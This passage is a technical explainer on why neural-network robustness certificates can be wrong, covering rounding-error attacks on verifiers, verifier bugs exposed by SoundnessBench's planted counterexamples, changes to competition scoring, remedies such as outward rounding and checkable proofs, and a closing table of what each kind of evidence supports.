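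Looser verifiers get some accidental protection because their slack usually exceeds the rounding error. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard got around this protection by designing the network as well as the input. One of the network's scores is a constant 10⁻⁷, and the other comes from a unit that never quite becomes active in real arithmetic. CROWN certified the prediction, but rounding error activated the unit in all five programs. Anyone who relies on a certificate when accepting networks from strangers could be exposed to this attack.

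Jia and Rinard reject verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the numerical error is that small for every network. Shrinking the ball helps only if it increases the smallest margin, which it won't do if the network's margin is a nearly constant 10⁻⁷ across the ball.

A verifier can handle its own rounding correctly and still be wrong about the deployed program. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸ gives 0, while subtracting 10⁸ first and then adding 1 gives 1. A verifier that subtracts first gets lower and upper bounds of exactly 1, which is correct for real numbers, but a program that adds first outputs 0. A malicious designer could include this sum in a network and make the network misbehave only when the result is 0. Szász and colleagues built networks that similarly detect the order or precision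 of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

### Bugs in verifiers

An ordinary programming error can do more damage than rounding, because it can invalidate every certificate for a type of network. Such errors are hard to notice when no other tool or attack finds a counterexample to the reported proof. In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark, and no participant found a counterexample. The organisers later found that these results were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

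*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples. The training loss makes each network misclassify chosen points near the edge of the allowed set by a small margin, and includes adversarial training to remove the counterexamples that attacks can find. Of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 small networks, 206 escaped both AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. If a verifier claims to prove robustness for an input that has one of these counterexamples, the proof is wrong.

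Three well-known verifiers produced false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, when branching on the networks' units, gave false proofs for all ten hidden counterexamples in two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each window of values with its mean. Both tools use the library auto_LiRPA, which always used the window's size as the step from one window to the next, even when the two differed. Because the tools shared this faulty code, their agreement did not confirm the results. The developers have fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 hidden counterexamples in three other networks, and the exact cause is still unknown. On most of the networks, no verifier produced a false proof.

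The planted counterexamples also suggest that attack evaluations can miss adversarial examples. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the counterexamples lie on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary in ℓ∞ distance, which makes them hard for an attack to find. Mądry and colleagues had noted that many restarts of PGD can't rule out isolated maxima, and these networks contain such maxima. But Zhou and colleagues trained the networks to have them, and the inputs had at most 75 values, so the result doesn't show that such maxima are common in ordinary networks.

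The competition has since adopted this kind of test. Kaulen and colleagues report that all the SoundnessBench instances of 2025 had counterexamples. The 2026 edition, described by Ladner and colleagues, added instances that tools could prove. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it, α,β-CROWN one and Vibecheck none. However, a penalty can also mean that a tool failed to supply a valid counterexample. Another benchmark translates logical formulas into networks so that the right answer is known in advance. Four tools solved all 100 of its instances.

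In a 2026 competition for neural network verifiers, ACT, which came tenth in the main ranking, reported proofs for all 200 instances of a vision-transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT received full marks because no tool found a counterexample. Its proofs may well be valid, but the competition's scoring can't confirm that.

The organisers also changed what counts as a counterexample. Earlier competitions allowed small numerical violations of the specification, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct for the same problem. In 2026, a counterexample could overturn a proof only if it satisfied the specification exactly when run with a fixed version of the reference software. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still give different results on other software.

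### Remedies

With outward rounding, the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its own rounding can only loosen the result. If it also adds in the same order as the deployed program, it gets bounds of 0 and 8 for the sum above, which include the program's output. Some incomplete verifiers already work this way. Jia and Rinard warn that a faster convolution algorithm or 16-bit hardware can invalidate the guarantee, and want developers to state which implementations their proofs cover. Allowing for every possible order of addition would loosen the bounds further. Szász and colleagues argue that a guarantee for the deployed program is much harder to compute.

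A solver could avoid rounding error by using exact fractions, but it would probably be slow, and the network would have to run in exact arithmetic too. Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting activations to multiples of a step s₀ and weights to multiples of s₁, so that every sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If a program's rounding error is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple removes it, so all such programs give the same answer. Researchers have studied robust training much less for these networks than for ordinary ones.

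A verifier can output a proof that a smaller, independent program checks. For the two-unit network with c = 3.5, the proof could consist of the two chords that bound the ReLUs. Using exact fractions, the checker confirms that each chord lies above its ReLU, then adds the chords and gets a margin of at least 0.5. If the verifier used branch and bound, the checker also has to confirm that the cases cover the whole allowed set. Checking a proof is mostly routine arithmetic, even when finding it takes hours.

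Zhou and colleagues report that existing proof-producing verifiers are tied to particular tools, and Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. The proof checker needs a correct description of the network, or it could repeat the average-pooling mistake. A checked proof about real numbers also does not show how rounding affects the deployed program.

Randomised smoothing avoids part of this problem. Its theorem holds for any base classifier, so f can be the program that runs, including its rounding. But the theorem also assumes Gaussian noise, and a computer's random numbers only approximate a Gaussian distribution.

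### Claims that each kind of evidence supports

The claims below apply to the inputs tested, under a stated norm or cost and within a stated radius or budget. Extending them to new inputs from the same population requires a margin for sampling error.

| Evidence | Permissible claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attack evaluation | True robust accuracy is at most the accuracy under attack. | How much lower the true figure is |
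| Distributional certificate | The average loss is at most the computed bound, however an attacker spends the average budget. | Which inputs fail, and whether the loss is smooth enough wherever the search could go |
| Deterministic certificate | No allowed change alters this prediction. True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy. | Whether uncertified inputs are robust, whether a certified prediction without a known label is right, and whether the verifier and the deployed arithmetic match the proof |
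| Probabilistic certificate | The same, for the smoothed classifier, with a stated chance of error for each input, such as 0.1%. | The same, as well as how the base network behaves alone and how often the sampled vote abstains |
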